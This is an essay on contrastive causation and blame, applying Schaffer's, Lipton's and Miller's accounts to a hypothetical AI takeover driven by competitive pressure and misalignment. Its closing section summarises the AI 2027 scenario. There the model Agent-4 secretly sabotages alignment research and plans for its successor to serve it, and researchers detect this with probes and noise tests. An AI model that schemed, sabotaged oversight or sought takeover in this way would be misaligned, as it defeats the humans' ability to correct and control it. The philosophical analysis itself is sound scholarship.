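# Contrastive causation and blame for an AI takeover

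## Causes, background conditions and contrasts

Contrastive causation is the view that a causal claim compares what happened with something that did not happen. Most philosophers treat causation as a link between two things, a cause and an effect. Contrastivists add alternatives to both, so a causal claim has the form "A rather than B caused C rather than D." The view matters most for events that people explain in several ways at once, such as a so far hypothetical catastrophe in which humans lose control to artificial intelligence (AI).

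Suppose a developer racing its rivals hurriedly releases an AI system, and the system takes power from humans. One investigator asks why this happened rather than a cautious deployment. The natural answer is competitive pressure, because the developer feared that a rival would release a system first. Another investigator asks why it happened rather than the release of an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intended. The natural answer is then misalignment. Both investigators describe the same events correctly, but they name different causes.

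An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. A system that breaks into a company's servers and loses access a week later has done harm but has not taken over. A takeover need not be violent or fast, and it can involve many systems that gain control piece by piece.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims or strategies that its developers did not intend and would reject. The definition includes strategies because a system may pursue the goal its developers gave it by means they would forbid. A misaligned system is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be too weak or have too few permissions to do much damage.

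Competitive pressure is the incentive to release a system early because rivals may release theirs first. It varies in strength, and it depends on what a developer believes about its rivals, so a developer can feel it even when no rival is close.

A cautious deployment is a delayed or restricted release under which even a misaligned system does no catastrophic harm. The developer might test the system for another year, or release it to a few users and tightly limit what it can act on. Such caution does not change the misalignment. So the first investigator is comparing the takeover with a world in which the model may be just as misaligned, while the second is comparing it with a world in which the developer may be in just as much of a hurry.

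### Too many causes

On the simplest test of causation, a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This is "but-for" causation, and lawyers call the factor a *sine qua non*. In *Causation Outside the Law*, the philosopher of science Lipton (1992) gives two everyday examples. An arsonist burns down a house, which would not have burned without the arsonist or without oxygen in the air. A car crashes because its brakes fail, but it also would not have crashed if the engine had been off. All four factors pass the test, though hardly anyone would call the oxygen or the running engine a cause.

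The list for the takeover is much longer. It may include both competitive pressure and misalignment, but it also includes the chips the system ran on, the power station that supplied them and the company's founding meeting. Some conditions that pass the test look entirely irrelevant. Lipton takes an example from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, the classic legal treatment. A driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed, and then collides with a lorry at a junction. If he had not sped earlier, he would have reached the junction at a different time and missed the lorry. The early speeding is a *sine qua non* of the crash, but Lipton denies that it was a cause because it did not make a crash more likely.

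The but-for test also misses some causes. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives the example of Patricia, who has a terminal disease and dies of a morphine overdose after a clerical error. The overdose killed her, but her death does not depend on it, because the disease would have killed her anyway. Philosophers call this preemption, in which one cause produces an effect before a backup cause can. Races between AI developers tend to create such backups. If a rival would have released an equally dangerous system a month later, humans would have lost control even without the first developer's release, so the but-for test does not count that release as a cause of the loss.

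The excess is the more common problem, and in practice people deal with it by calling one factor "the cause" and treating the rest as background. This is called causal selection. A background condition is a factor that the outcome depended on but that speakers take for granted. John Stuart Mill thought causal selection had no scientific basis. Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism* (2012), quotes his complaint about "the capricious manner in which we select from among the conditions". David Lewis, whose theory of causation started from but-for dependence, also wanted a concept that treats all the factors alike, and he dismissed the distinction between causes and conditions as "invidious discrimination".

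The usual illustration is a forest fire started by lightning. The rangers say that the lightning caused the fire, and they would deny that oxygen did. Hilary Putnam imagined visitors from Venus who see the same fire and attribute it to the oxygen in the planet's atmosphere. The fire would not have happened if either the lightning or the oxygen had been absent, so the but-for test cannot settle the disagreement. Neither group seems to have misunderstood the fire.

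J. L. Mackie proposed a rule for how people select a cause from among the conditions, a choice Mill had considered capricious. In Mackie's account, a causal statement answers a question asked with a range of cases in mind, which he called the causal field. "What caused this explosion?" means "What made the difference between this case and the cases in the field where nothing exploded?" A factor that all the cases in the field share cannot be the answer. The rangers have in mind the same forest on other days, when there was oxygen but no lightning, so they name the lightning as the cause. The Venusians have in mind places where lightning strikes but sets nothing alight because there is no oxygen, so they name the oxygen. Schaffer adopts Mackie's account of selection and concedes to Mill that the choice of comparison can be capricious, but once the comparison is fixed, what counts as the cause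 is predictable.

Hart and Honoré proposed a different rule, under which a cause is either a voluntary human act or something abnormal, and whatever belongs to the normal running of things is a mere condition. Oxygen is normal in a house, but it can be the cause of a fire in a laboratory built to keep it out. The rule also fits cases where the norm is moral. If Byron promises to water a neighbour's plant but does not, and the plant dies, people readily say that his failure killed it. They do not say this of Chris, another neighbour who did not water the plant but had never promised to.

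Lipton objects that these judgments depend less on normality than they seem to. In one of Hart and Honoré's cases, a man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer. Hart and Honoré say that each picks what is abnormal from their own point of view. Lipton replies that the parsnips would be a good explanation even if the man ate them at every meal, and the ulcer would be a good one even if most people had ulcers. The wife and the doctor are making different comparisons. She wants to know why he is ill today when he was well yesterday, while the doctor wants to know why he falls ill when other people who eat parsnips do not. The reply seems right, and it also applies to the takeover. Pressure to release early could be normal throughout an industry and still have made the difference between a hasty release and a cautious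 one.

### Contrasts on the effect, on the cause and on both

Mackie's field is a loose range of cases. Later philosophers replaced it with contrasts, which are the specific alternatives that a speaker names or implies with "rather than".

Philosophers first added a contrast to the effect. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that why-questions have this structure, and others extended the idea from explanation to causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Adam, who is hungry and eats an apple. His hunger caused him to eat the apple rather than toss it aside, but not to eat the apple rather than a pear, since a hungry man would have eaten either. On this account, causation relates three things: c causes e rather than e\*, where e\*, the effect contrast, is what might have happened instead of e.

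Christopher Hitchcock put the contrast on the cause and worked with probabilities. His causal claims have the form "c rather than c\* causes e", where c\* is the cause contrast. Suppose Paul smokes a pack of cigarettes a day and develops lung cancer. Smoking a pack a day rather than nothing is a cause of his cancer because it raised his chance of getting it, but smoking a pack a day rather than two packs is not, because it didn't raise that chance. Whether Paul's habit raised his risk therefore has no answer until someone specifies what the habit is being compared with.

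Hitchcock (1996), in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, also connected two literatures that had developed almost separately, one on stress in causal claims and the other on stress in why-questions. The first began with Fred Dretske in 1977, and the Encyclopedia adapts an example from him. Susan steals a bike from a shop whose security would have caught her whatever she stole. The claim that her *stealing* the bike caused her arrest sounds true, but the claim that her stealing *the bike* caused her arrest sounds false, even though both refer to the same theft. A contrastivist can say that the stress changes the alternative, so the first claim compares stealing the bike with buying it, and the second compares it with stealing the shop's canoe.

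Schaffer combined contrasts for causes with contrasts for effects in 2005 and defended the result again in 2012. He holds that a causal claim, stated in full, has four places: c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*. He offers a test, which he calls rough, on which the claim is true if e\* would have occurred had c\* occurred. This keeps the spirit of but-for dependence, but one imagines a stated replacement for the cause rather than just its absence.

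A railway switch with three settings illustrates the test. "Broken" sends the train down a damaged track to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there fast. The signalman chooses local, and the passengers arrive safely. His choosing local rather than broken caused them to arrive rather than derail, but his choosing local rather than express did not, because the express track would have brought them in just as safely.

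| The setting | The outcome | Under the alternative setting | The claim is |
|---|---|---|---|
| local rather than broken | arriving rather than derailing | the train derails | true |
| local rather than express | arriving rather than derailing | the train still arrives | false |
| local rather than express | arriving slowly rather than fast | the train arrives fast | true |
| local rather than broken | arriving slowly rather than fast | the train derails | false |

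The signalman set the switch once, and the passengers arrived once. Nothing about the track or the train changes from row to row. If a bystander leaves the contrasts out and says only that the setting caused the passengers to arrive, a listener who had feared the broken track will agree and a listener who was expecting the express will not. (Whether the contrast belongs to the meaning of the bystander's sentence or only to the conversation around it is a matter of dispute.)

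The two answers about the takeover can both be right because they use different contrasts. In one, c is high competitive pressure, c\* is low pressure, and the effect contrast is a cautious deployment. This claim is true if the developer would have deployed cautiously under low pressure. In the other, c is the system's misalignment, c\* is its being aligned, and the effect contrast is the release of an aligned model. This claim is true if the developer would have released an aligned system in the same hurry and humans would have stayed in charge. Both conditions can hold in the same world. Whether they would both hold in any real world depends on developers and their systems, and no theory of causation can settle that.

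The test requires a speaker to state the alternative. James Woodward gives a practical reason for this. Anyone who manipulates a cause changes it from one state to another particular state, and the result depends on what the new state is. "Low competitive pressure" does not specify a particular state. It might mean that the developer has no rivals, that its rivals are two years behind, or that they have all signed an agreement to slow down, and the developer might behave differently in each case.

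Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, deals with vague alternatives of this kind by letting each contrast be a set. In one example, a defence minister takes office and sets a budget of a billion dollars. If every other candidate would have set a lower budget, the minister's taking office caused a higher one. If some would have spent less and others more, causation is not well defined for the set as a whole, because Northcott requires that either all its members lead to the contrasting outcome or none does. Likewise, if only some of the less competitive worlds are worlds of caution, the claim that competition caused the takeover needs a narrower contrast before it is either true or false.

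Contrasts solve only some of the but-for test's problems. In Patricia's case, the overdose rather than the correct dose caused her to die on that day rather than later, but it did not cause her to die rather than recover. Suppose instead that the disease would have killed her at the same moment. The correct dose would then have made no difference to the time of her death, so the overdose fails Schaffer's rough test even though the morphine killed her. The same problem arises for a takeover when an equally dangerous rival is close behind, so a release's failing the test in that case is weak evidence that it was not a cause.

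### Lipton's difference condition

Lipton proposed a different rule, for contrastive explanation. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. In his standard example, from *Making a Difference*, Smith contracts paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith had syphilis and Jones never did, so the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. If Jones had also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis would not explain the contrast, though it would still be a cause of his paresis. Lipton modelled the rule on Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looks for what only the first case has.

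The rule handles another of Hart and Honoré's examples, a famine in India that a peasant attributes to drought and an international food agency to the government's failure to store grain. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in earlier years, when the stores were just as empty but the rains were good, and the empty stores explain why it came to India rather than to other dry countries that had reserves.

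Schaffer's test is whether e\* would follow in place of e if an imagined cause c\* replaced c. Lipton's condition starts from two outcomes and compares their histories, which in the easy cases are both real. The outcomes on either side of "rather than" can therefore be compatible for Lipton, since Smith and Jones could both have paresis, and India and Egypt could both have famines. Lipton's condition also requires no replacement for the cause. It is enough that the other history lacks a counterpart to it.

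The two rules sometimes disagree. Lipton discusses David Lewis's 1979 trip to Monash University in Australia, when he might have gone to Oxford. Suppose that Lewis goes only where he is invited, and that both universities invited him. Lipton says that the Monash invitation then fails to explain why Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford, because Oxford invited him too. By Schaffer's test, the invitation does count as a cause of his going to Monash rather than Oxford, because without it he would presumably have gone to Oxford. A race between two developers can have the same structure. If both were under equal pressure, then by Lipton's condition pressure cannot explain why the first developer's system took power rather than the second's. By Schaffer's test, the pressure on the first developer may well have caused that outcome, provided that the first developer would otherwise have waited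 and the second's system would have taken power instead.

Lipton saw that his condition works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare. Heat makes the mercury in a thermometer rise rather than fall, for example, but there is no second thermometer to compare it with. A takeover would be harder still, since it would happen once, and the cautious deployment of the same system would have no history to inspect. He suggests that a real comparison often stands in for an imaginary one. Someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones fell ill mostly wants to know what would have been different about Smith had he stayed well, and Jones helps by settling what to hold constant. An earlier release that ended harmlessly could serve the same purpose for a takeover, but it would be a poor match because the two releases would differ in many ways, and Lipton leaves open what to do when there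 are several differences.

He also leaves open what counts as a "corresponding" event. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence is clearly irrelevant. Treating absences as causes raises a further puzzle, since countless things fail to happen before any event and only a few of those absences explain it. Lavelle and Botterill (2013), in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, make a small change to Lipton's condition to separate the explanatory absences from the rest. An inquiry into a takeover would need some way to do this, because many of its findings would be omissions, such as a test that nobody ran.

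### What caused it, what explains it and who is to blame

People who dispute "the cause" of a disaster tend to conflate three questions: what caused it, what explains it, and who is to blame for it. A theory of contrasts bears directly on causation and explanation, but only indirectly on blame.

A causal claim with its contrasts specified describes what would have happened under a stated alternative, and its truth does not depend on who is asking. A person can consistently accept both true claims about the railway switch, and can likewise accept that pressure and misalignment each caused a takeover relative to some alternative.

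Explanation depends partly on what the person asking wants to know. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A causal history is enormous, so a useful explanation has to be selective, and the explainer can use the contrast to decide where to look. Lipton imagines a car that belches thick black smoke, whose owner is given a complete set of conditions that together guarantee the smoke. The set is little help, because many of those conditions also keep the engine running, and if the owner removes one of them the car may stop. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Not everyone separates causation from explanation in this way. Michael Strevens holds that an ordinary statement of the form "c was a cause of e" is already a claim about what explains e.

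Showing that someone caused a harm is not enough to show that they are to blame for it. Hart and Honoré describe a defendant who carelessly leaves a lift shaft open and unguarded. A lad who knows that the lift is not there pretends to be its operator and invites a visitor to step in, and the visitor falls. On their account, the lad's trick breaks the causal connection between the carelessness and the injury. Lipton disagrees. He thinks that perhaps nobody should hold the defendant responsible, and that the lad certainly deserves blame, but that leaving the shaft open was still a cause of the injury, especially if the lad was only taking an opportunity and would not have found another way to do harm. The developer in the takeover story might similarly argue that it only left something open and the system did the rest. If Lipton is right, that argument does not show that the developer's actions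 were not a cause of the takeover. Whether it lessens the developer's blame depends on other things, including what the developer knew and what it could have done instead.

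## A race that ends in takeover, tested against different contrasts

The developer's alternatives depend on facts that the takeover story leaves open, such as whether the developer would have waited if its rivals had been further behind, and whether waiting would have helped. Stipulating these facts in a small model makes it possible to check which causal claims are true in that model. The model has two inputs: whether competitive pressure is high or low, and whether the AI system is misaligned or aligned. The developer releases the system now if pressure is high and holds it back if pressure is low. Releasing now leads to a catastrophic takeover if the system is misaligned and to a safe release if it is aligned. Holding back leads to a cautious deployment either way.

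| | Misaligned system | Aligned system |
|---|---|---|
| **High pressure** | catastrophe | safe release |
| **Low pressure** | cautious deployment | cautious deployment |

In the actual case, pressure is high and the system is misaligned, so the outcome is in the top left cell. Neither input depends on the other, so lower pressure would have moved the outcome one cell down, and an aligned system would have moved it one cell to the right.

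By Schaffer's test, a causal claim is true if the effect contrast would have occurred had the cause contrast occurred. Under low pressure, the outcome would have been a cautious deployment, so high rather than low pressure caused a catastrophe rather than a cautious deployment. It did not cause a catastrophe rather than a safe release, because under low pressure the developer would not have released the system at that point. Misalignment rather than alignment caused a catastrophe rather than a safe release, but it did not cause a catastrophe rather than a cautious deployment.

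| | A catastrophe rather than a cautious deployment | A catastrophe rather than a safe release |
|---|---|---|
| **High rather than low pressure caused** | true | false |
| **A misaligned rather than an aligned system caused** | false | true |

The "false" for misalignment is correct even though an aligned system would have averted the catastrophe. The developer would still have released that system in a hurry, and a hurried release is not a cautious deployment.

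The "false" for pressure rules out an answer that a developer might give. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton that Alan Garfinkel used to argue that explanations are contrastive. A journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and he supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other things, but not why he robbed banks rather than giving up robbery. If a developer is asked why it released a dangerous system rather than a safe one, and replies that its rivals were close behind, it also answers a different question, because in the model the rivals would have been just as close if the system had been safe.

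### Coarser and finer contrasts

Many people who asked why a takeover happened would have no particular alternative in mind except that it didn't happen. Three of the four cells contain no catastrophe, and either low pressure or an aligned system is enough to lead to one of those cells. Pressure and misalignment therefore both pass Schaffer's test against the coarse contrast "no catastrophe". The chips and the company's founding meeting pass too, so the test is hardly more selective here than the but-for test.

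Whether the answer is pressure or misalignment therefore depends on the detail in the effect contrast. Adding "rather than" to a question narrows the answer only if the words that follow rule out some of the ways the catastrophe might not have happened.

If the contrast is even more detailed, no single factor may pass the test. Suppose someone asks why there was a catastrophe rather than a cautious deployment of an aligned system. The cautious deployment is in the bottom right cell, and changing only one input does not lead there. Low pressure alone leads to the cautious deployment of a misaligned system, and alignment alone leads to the hurried release of an aligned one. The two factors therefore pass only together. The question is a natural one, because it compares the takeover with a world in which the developer got everything right.

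### Miller's definition of a contrastive cause

Miller, a computer scientist, has a definition that gives the same answers to the two original questions and handles the demanding one better. He uses structural causal models, and the race model is one of these. In such a model, some variables get their values from outside, and the rest are determined by other variables through fixed rules. To work out what would have happened, one overrides a variable's value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

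Miller starts from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an ordinary cause. A factor is a cause of an outcome if both are actual, if changing the factor would have removed the outcome, and if the factor has no superfluous parts. In imagining the change, one may hold some other variables at the values they actually had. Miller's contrastive cause is then a pair, made up of an actual value and an alternative value of the same variable or variables, that meets five conditions:

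1. The actual value is at least part of a cause of what happened.
2. The alternative outcome, which Miller calls the foil, did not happen.
3. In some possible setting of the model, the alternative value is at least part of a cause of the foil.
4. The actual and alternative values have nothing in common. This is Miller's version of Lipton's difference condition.
5. The pair is as large as it can be while still meeting the other conditions.

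His example is a program that labels images of small animals. It labels an animal "bee" if it has six legs, five compound eyes, a stinger and four wings, and "fly" if it has six legs, five compound eyes, no stinger and two wings. An animal that matches no entry in its list gets the label "unknown". When the program labels an animal "bee" rather than "fly", the contrastive causes are the stinger rather than no stinger, and four wings rather than two. The six legs were a cause of the label "bee", because with five legs the label would have been "unknown". But six legs would also have been a cause of the label "fly", so they do not explain the difference.

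The fourth condition excludes high pressure as a cause of takeover rather than safe release, because high pressure would also have been a cause of the safe release had the system been aligned. Without the pressure, the developer would have held the system back. Six legs are excluded in the fly example for the same reason. The third condition excludes misalignment as a cause of takeover rather than cautious deployment, because it requires an alternative value that would cause the cautious deployment. In this model alignment never does so, since holding back works just as well with a misaligned system.

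Miller and Schaffer disagree about whether the stinger caused the program to label the animal "bee" rather than "fly". If the animal had lacked a stinger but kept its four wings, the program would have output "unknown", so the stinger is not a cause by Schaffer's test. Miller counts it as one because its absence would have been part of what made the program output "fly". He requires only that all the changes made together would have produced the foil. The takeover has the same structure when the foil is a cautious deployment of an aligned system. By Schaffer's test, neither pressure nor misalignment alone is then a cause, while Miller counts each as part of the difference. Miller's verdict seems more useful for an inquiry meant to list everything that needed to change. He does not claim to have proved his definition correct, and he says it is hard to argue that any such definition is.

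Put more simply, a contrast removes cells from the table. Lipton, whom Miller quotes, held that to ask "Why P rather than Q?" is to ask why P happened, presupposing that either P or Q would. On this reading, if the only possibilities are a catastrophe and a safe release, the bottom row disappears, and the only possible move from the actual cell is to the right. If the only possibilities are a catastrophe and a cautious deployment, the top right cell disappears, and the only possible move is down.

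### Does the contrast name its own answer?

This may seem trivial. Someone who asks why the takeover happened rather than the release of an aligned model has already mentioned alignment, so misalignment is an unsurprising answer.

The objection is nearly right for this contrast, but the answer still depends on what would have happened with an aligned system. The model stipulates that outcome, which could be different for a real developer. A questioner can also avoid mentioning alignment by asking why the takeover happened rather than an equally early and wide release that left humans in control. In the model the answer is still misalignment, but that answer would be informative in a real case, because other changes, such as better monitoring, might also have kept humans in control.

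The objection fails for "cautious deployment" because that contrast does not mention pressure. A developer might hold a system back because a regulator ordered it to, because the system failed a test or because its staff threatened to resign. The contrast identifies pressure as the cause only because the model has a rule that low pressure leads the developer to hold back. If the founders had wanted an early release whatever their rivals did, the same question would have had a different answer.

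A more serious difficulty is that the developer's decision to release the system passes the test as well as the pressure does, since holding back would have led to a cautious deployment. The contrast rules out misalignment as an answer, but we need a further contrast to choose between the pressure and the decision it produced. If we ask why the developer released the system rather than holding it back, the pressure is an answer and the decision is not, because the decision is what we are trying to explain. If we ask why the takeover happened rather than the developer's resisting the same pressure, the decision is the answer, because the pressure is the same on both sides. In the model nobody resists high pressure, so this last contrast requires overriding the rule that links pressure to release. Real developers can presumably resist it to some degree, but the test can't show how far that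 affects their blame.

Dennis Temple tried another way to explain away contrastive questions. In Miller's summary, Temple held that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a single, longer fact. The table gives a reason to doubt this. The three outcomes exclude one another, so "a catastrophe and not a cautious deployment" and "a catastrophe and not a safe release" are both true in the top left cell and nowhere else. If Temple were right, the two investigators would be asking about the same fact and should accept the same answers. But one can properly reject an answer that the other accepts.

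### Changing one assumption at a time

The verdicts so far depend on the model's rules, some of which are doubtful. Perhaps the most doubtful is the rule that alignment does not depend on pressure. Suppose instead that a developer in a hurry cuts its safety work and the cuts make the system misaligned, whereas under low pressure the system would have been aligned. Lowering the pressure now leads from the top left cell to the bottom right one, because the developer builds an aligned system and also holds it back. Pressure then explains what both investigators wanted to know, which is why there was a catastrophe rather than a cautious deployment and why the developer released a misaligned model rather than an aligned one. It even passes against the demanding contrast that neither factor could meet alone under the original rules.

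However, if the second investigator's contrast is specifically an aligned model released on the same day, low pressure throughout would not have produced it, because the developer would have waited to release. Pressure that was low during training and high only at the end would have produced it.

Misalignment is still a cause in this variation. If someone had fixed the system and left the pressure as it was, the release would have been safe. But pressure and misalignment are now links in one causal chain, so an investigator who holds misalignment constant can overlook the effect of pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* illustrates the mistake with unprotected sex, which causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection. Among people who already have HIV, those who caught it through sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it in another way,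 but it would be absurd to conclude that unprotected sex does not cause AIDS. The usual rule is to hold constant the other causes of an effect, except those that the factor under study produces. When asking what pressure does, one should therefore hold misalignment constant in the original model, where it does not depend on pressure, but not in this variation, where pressure produces it.

A different doubt concerns the rule that holding back prevents the catastrophe. Imagine a misaligned system that behaves well in testing, however long it is tested. A developer under low pressure tests it for another year, finds nothing wrong, releases it widely and loses control of it. In this case, high rather than low pressure did not cause a takeover rather than a cautious deployment, because low pressure would not have led to a cautious deployment either. (A long delay is not enough to make a deployment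 cautious.) The difference in pressure only caused the takeover to happen this year rather than next year. Schaffer gives a similar example, borrowed from Michael McDermott, in which John McEnroe's tension caused him to serve awkwardly rather than gracefully but did not cause him to serve, because he was going to serve anyway. Misalignment still caused a takeover rather than a safe release.

This variation is a serious problem for anyone who blames a takeover on the race. How much difference pressure makes depends on how much a developer would learn by waiting, which the developer cannot be sure of in advance. If slow testing would have caught the flaw in some cases but not others, lower pressure would have made a takeover less likely but still possible.

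Now suppose that testing works, but an equally dangerous rival is a month behind and would act as a backup cause. If the contrast is a cautious deployment that left humans in charge, high pressure on this developer fails Schaffer's rough test. Misalignment also fails, because an aligned system from this developer would only have delayed the loss of control, unless it could have stopped the rival's system. Otherwise, both factors pass only when the contrast is a takeover one month later.

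Miller's definition gives a different result because it builds on Halpern and Pearl's, which lets one hold other variables at their actual values. In the actual world the rival released nothing, since the first system had already taken over. If one holds that fact fixed, lower pressure again leads to a cautious deployment, and pressure counts as a contrastive cause. This fits the common judgement that a release that ends in a takeover is among the takeover's causes, even when another release would soon have led to one anyway. But it is a poor guide to prevention, because a government that had persuaded this developer to wait would have delayed the takeover by only a month.

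With a rival this close, the verdict depends on what "low pressure" means. If it means that the developer ignores its rivals, the rival is still there and humans still lose control. If it means that no rival is close, the backup is gone too, and pressure passes even the rough test. By Northcott's rule in *Causation and contrast classes*, "low pressure" therefore gives no well-defined verdict unless we specify whether the imagined change affects one developer or all of them.

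### This developer and this year

The contrasts so far have all been imaginary outcomes of the same race. People also compare a disaster with other actual cases, as Lipton did with Smith and Jones. Miller gives the other case its own name, "surrogate", which he takes from Petri Ylikoski, and rewords the question as "Why P here but Q there?" For example, someone might ask why this developer's system took power while another developer's did not.

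Miller describes Germund Hesslow's test for answering questions of this kind. A factor explains why one thing has a property that a reference class of other things lacks if two counterfactuals are true: the others would have had the property if they had had the factor, and this one would not have had the property without the factor. Hesslow's example is a barn that burned down after someone dropped a lit cigarette in the hay. Other barns would have burned if someone had dropped a cigarette in them, so the cigarette explains the fire. Oxygen does not explain it, because the other barns also have oxygen and did not burn.

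For the takeover, the answer depends on which other developers are in the reference class. If they hurried just as much but their systems were aligned, misalignment meets both conditions and haste meets only the second. If their systems were equally misaligned but they held them back, haste meets both conditions and misalignment meets only the second. If the class contains both kinds of developer, neither factor meets the first condition, because some of the others were hasty, some had misaligned systems, and none caused a catastrophe. Only the combination of haste and misalignment explains why this developer differs from all of them. "This developer rather than another" is therefore about as vague as "no catastrophe" until someone says which other developers are meant.

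The contrast "now rather than ten years later" is about timing, and it can pick out causes that the other contrasts leave in the background. If the chips that the system needed would have taken another ten years to arrive without heavy investment, then the investment caused the takeover to happen now rather than ten years later. Pressure also caused this if racing made the whole industry move a decade faster, but not if low pressure would have delayed the release by only a year.

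Whether misalignment explains the date of the takeover depends on the alternative being considered. Schaffer makes a similar point about the death of Socrates, who drank hemlock at dusk. Drinking hemlock rather than wine made a difference to whether Socrates died, but we would not usually say that it made a difference to when he died. It did make a difference to when, Schaffer adds, if the alternative is Socrates dying at a ripe old age. If an aligned system would have kept humans in charge for ten years, until a misaligned successor arrived, then the actual system's misalignment would explain why the takeover happened now rather than later.

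### Degrees of competition

Real competition comes in degrees, and it is more likely to change the risk of a disaster than to determine whether one happens. In *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, Hitchcock (1993) discusses a drug trial with three treatment levels instead of two. Patients have a 20% chance of recovery on a placebo, 40% on a moderate dose and 90% on a strong dose. A moderate dose raises the chance of recovery compared with the placebo but lowers it compared with the strong dose.

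The figures in the next table are invented, and they only illustrate how the comparison works.

| Competition between developers | Invented risk of catastrophe | Effect of a two-rival race compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| No race | 2% | raises the risk by 8 percentage points |
| Race between two rivals | 10% | no difference |
| All-out race | 30% | lowers the risk by 20 percentage points |

The two-rival race made the catastrophe five times as likely as no race would have, but a third as likely as an all-out race would have.

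Comparing the two-rival race with its absence does not avoid the choice between these alternatives, as Hitchcock's trial shows. "Not a moderate dose" covers both the placebo and the strong dose, so the chance of recovery without a moderate dose depends on how many patients get each. If the numbers are equal, that chance is 55%. A moderate dose, at 40%, would then seem to prevent recovery, and a doctor whose patient could not afford the strong dose would have a reason to prescribe nothing. The moderate dose seems beneficial only if there are more than five placebos for every two strong doses. Hitchcock finds it absurd for a drug's effect to depend on such a ratio rather than on chemistry and physiology. The invented figures for the race happen to give the same threshold. If no race and an all-out race are equally likely alternatives, the average risk without a two-rival race is 16%, and the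 two-rival race seems to protect humanity. It seems to endanger humanity only if no race is more than two and a half times as likely as an all-out race.

Hitchcock's solution is to treat the whole relation between dose and recovery as the causal fact. "A moderate dose helps" is one comparison drawn from that relation, usually with a placebo. The corresponding fact about competition would be a curve giving the risk of takeover at every level of rivalry. Nobody has such a curve, and the risk need not always rise with rivalry. Suppose the risk were 2% for a developer with no rivals, 1% for two rivals who watched each other closely, and still 30% for an all-out race. There would then be no definite answer to whether competition as such raises the risk, because some kinds would raise it and others would lower it.

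Paul Humphreys wanted to compare every cause with a single neutral state, such as the placebo. For competition, "no race" looks like a natural neutral state. Hitchcock objects that many quantities have no suitable neutral value. Take a blood pressure of 180/120, which is dangerously high. If the neutral value is zero, this blood pressure promotes survival, since nobody survives with none. If the neutral value is the healthiest one, the healthiest blood pressure by definition has no effect on survival. Both results are hard to accept. In *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, Hitchcock goes further, arguing that there is "no objectively correct alternative". He describes a golfer who slices her ball badly, but it bounces off a tree and into the hole. The slice raised the chance of a hole-in-one compared with not swinging at all, but lowered it compared with hitting the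 ball squarely. When we make the second comparison, we say that the ball went in despite the slice. Likewise, after a takeover that followed limited competition between developers, people who had feared an all-out race could say that the takeover happened despite the limited competition, while people who had hoped for no race could say that it happened because of the competition.

Even with a stated alternative, a difference in risk is evidence of causation only if the other causes of the catastrophe are the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which smokers mostly live in the country, and city air causes more lung cancer than smoking does. Smokers could then have less lung cancer than non-smokers overall, even though smoking raises the risk in both places. A comparison of AI races could mislead in the same way if the fiercest races took place under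 the strictest regulators.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a cause must raise the risk against every background. Ellery Eells thought it must, while Brian Skyrms required only that it raise the risk against at least one background and lower it against none. In the two-by-two model, high pressure raises the risk if the system is misaligned and makes no difference if it is aligned. Eells would therefore call pressure a mixed cause across all developers, and Skyrms would call it a cause. The same is true of misalignment, which raises the risk only under high pressure. The Encyclopedia treats a similar dispute between Eells and John Dupré as one about how best to use the word "cause", and this dispute also seems to be about word use.

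A harder problem is that a factor can raise the risk of an event without causing it, even when the event happens. Hitchcock imagines two gunmen who fire independently at a Ming vase, each with a 50% chance of hitting it. The first hits and the second misses. The second shot raised the chance that the vase would break from 50% to 75%, but it did not break the vase, as one could confirm by tracing the bullets. Some philosophers, including Humphreys and Lewis, have held that where chance is involved, each cause contributes to the overall probability and there is nothing more to find out. That may be right for the emission of a photon, but it is wrong for the vase. A takeover would probably be more like the vase, because the developer's messages and minutes could show what led to the release. If they showed that the founders had set the release date before any rival appeared and never reconsidered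 it, the race might have raised the risk of a takeover without causing the one that happened.

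## The two endings of the AI 2027 scenario

The developer in the race model was only a rule for when to release. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, gives a much fuller account of a race that ends in takeover. It is a forecast in the form of a story about an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo in 2026, say that millions of people have read it. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone and one in which humans keep control. Readers can therefore compare two histories, as Lipton's difference condition requires.

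### The vote on Agent-4

By September 2027, OpenBrain's best system is Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part aimed at honesty, but outside a few narrow areas OpenBrain could not tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to do research and gain influence, with almost no concern for people. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than follow the company's rules.

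The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. An older system, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research when random noise disturbs its workings, as though it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal states also pick up thoughts of deception and takeover during unrelated tasks, but these probes often give false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Their opponents reply that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind, after China stole one of OpenBrain's earlier models.

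A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government responds to the outcry by setting up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

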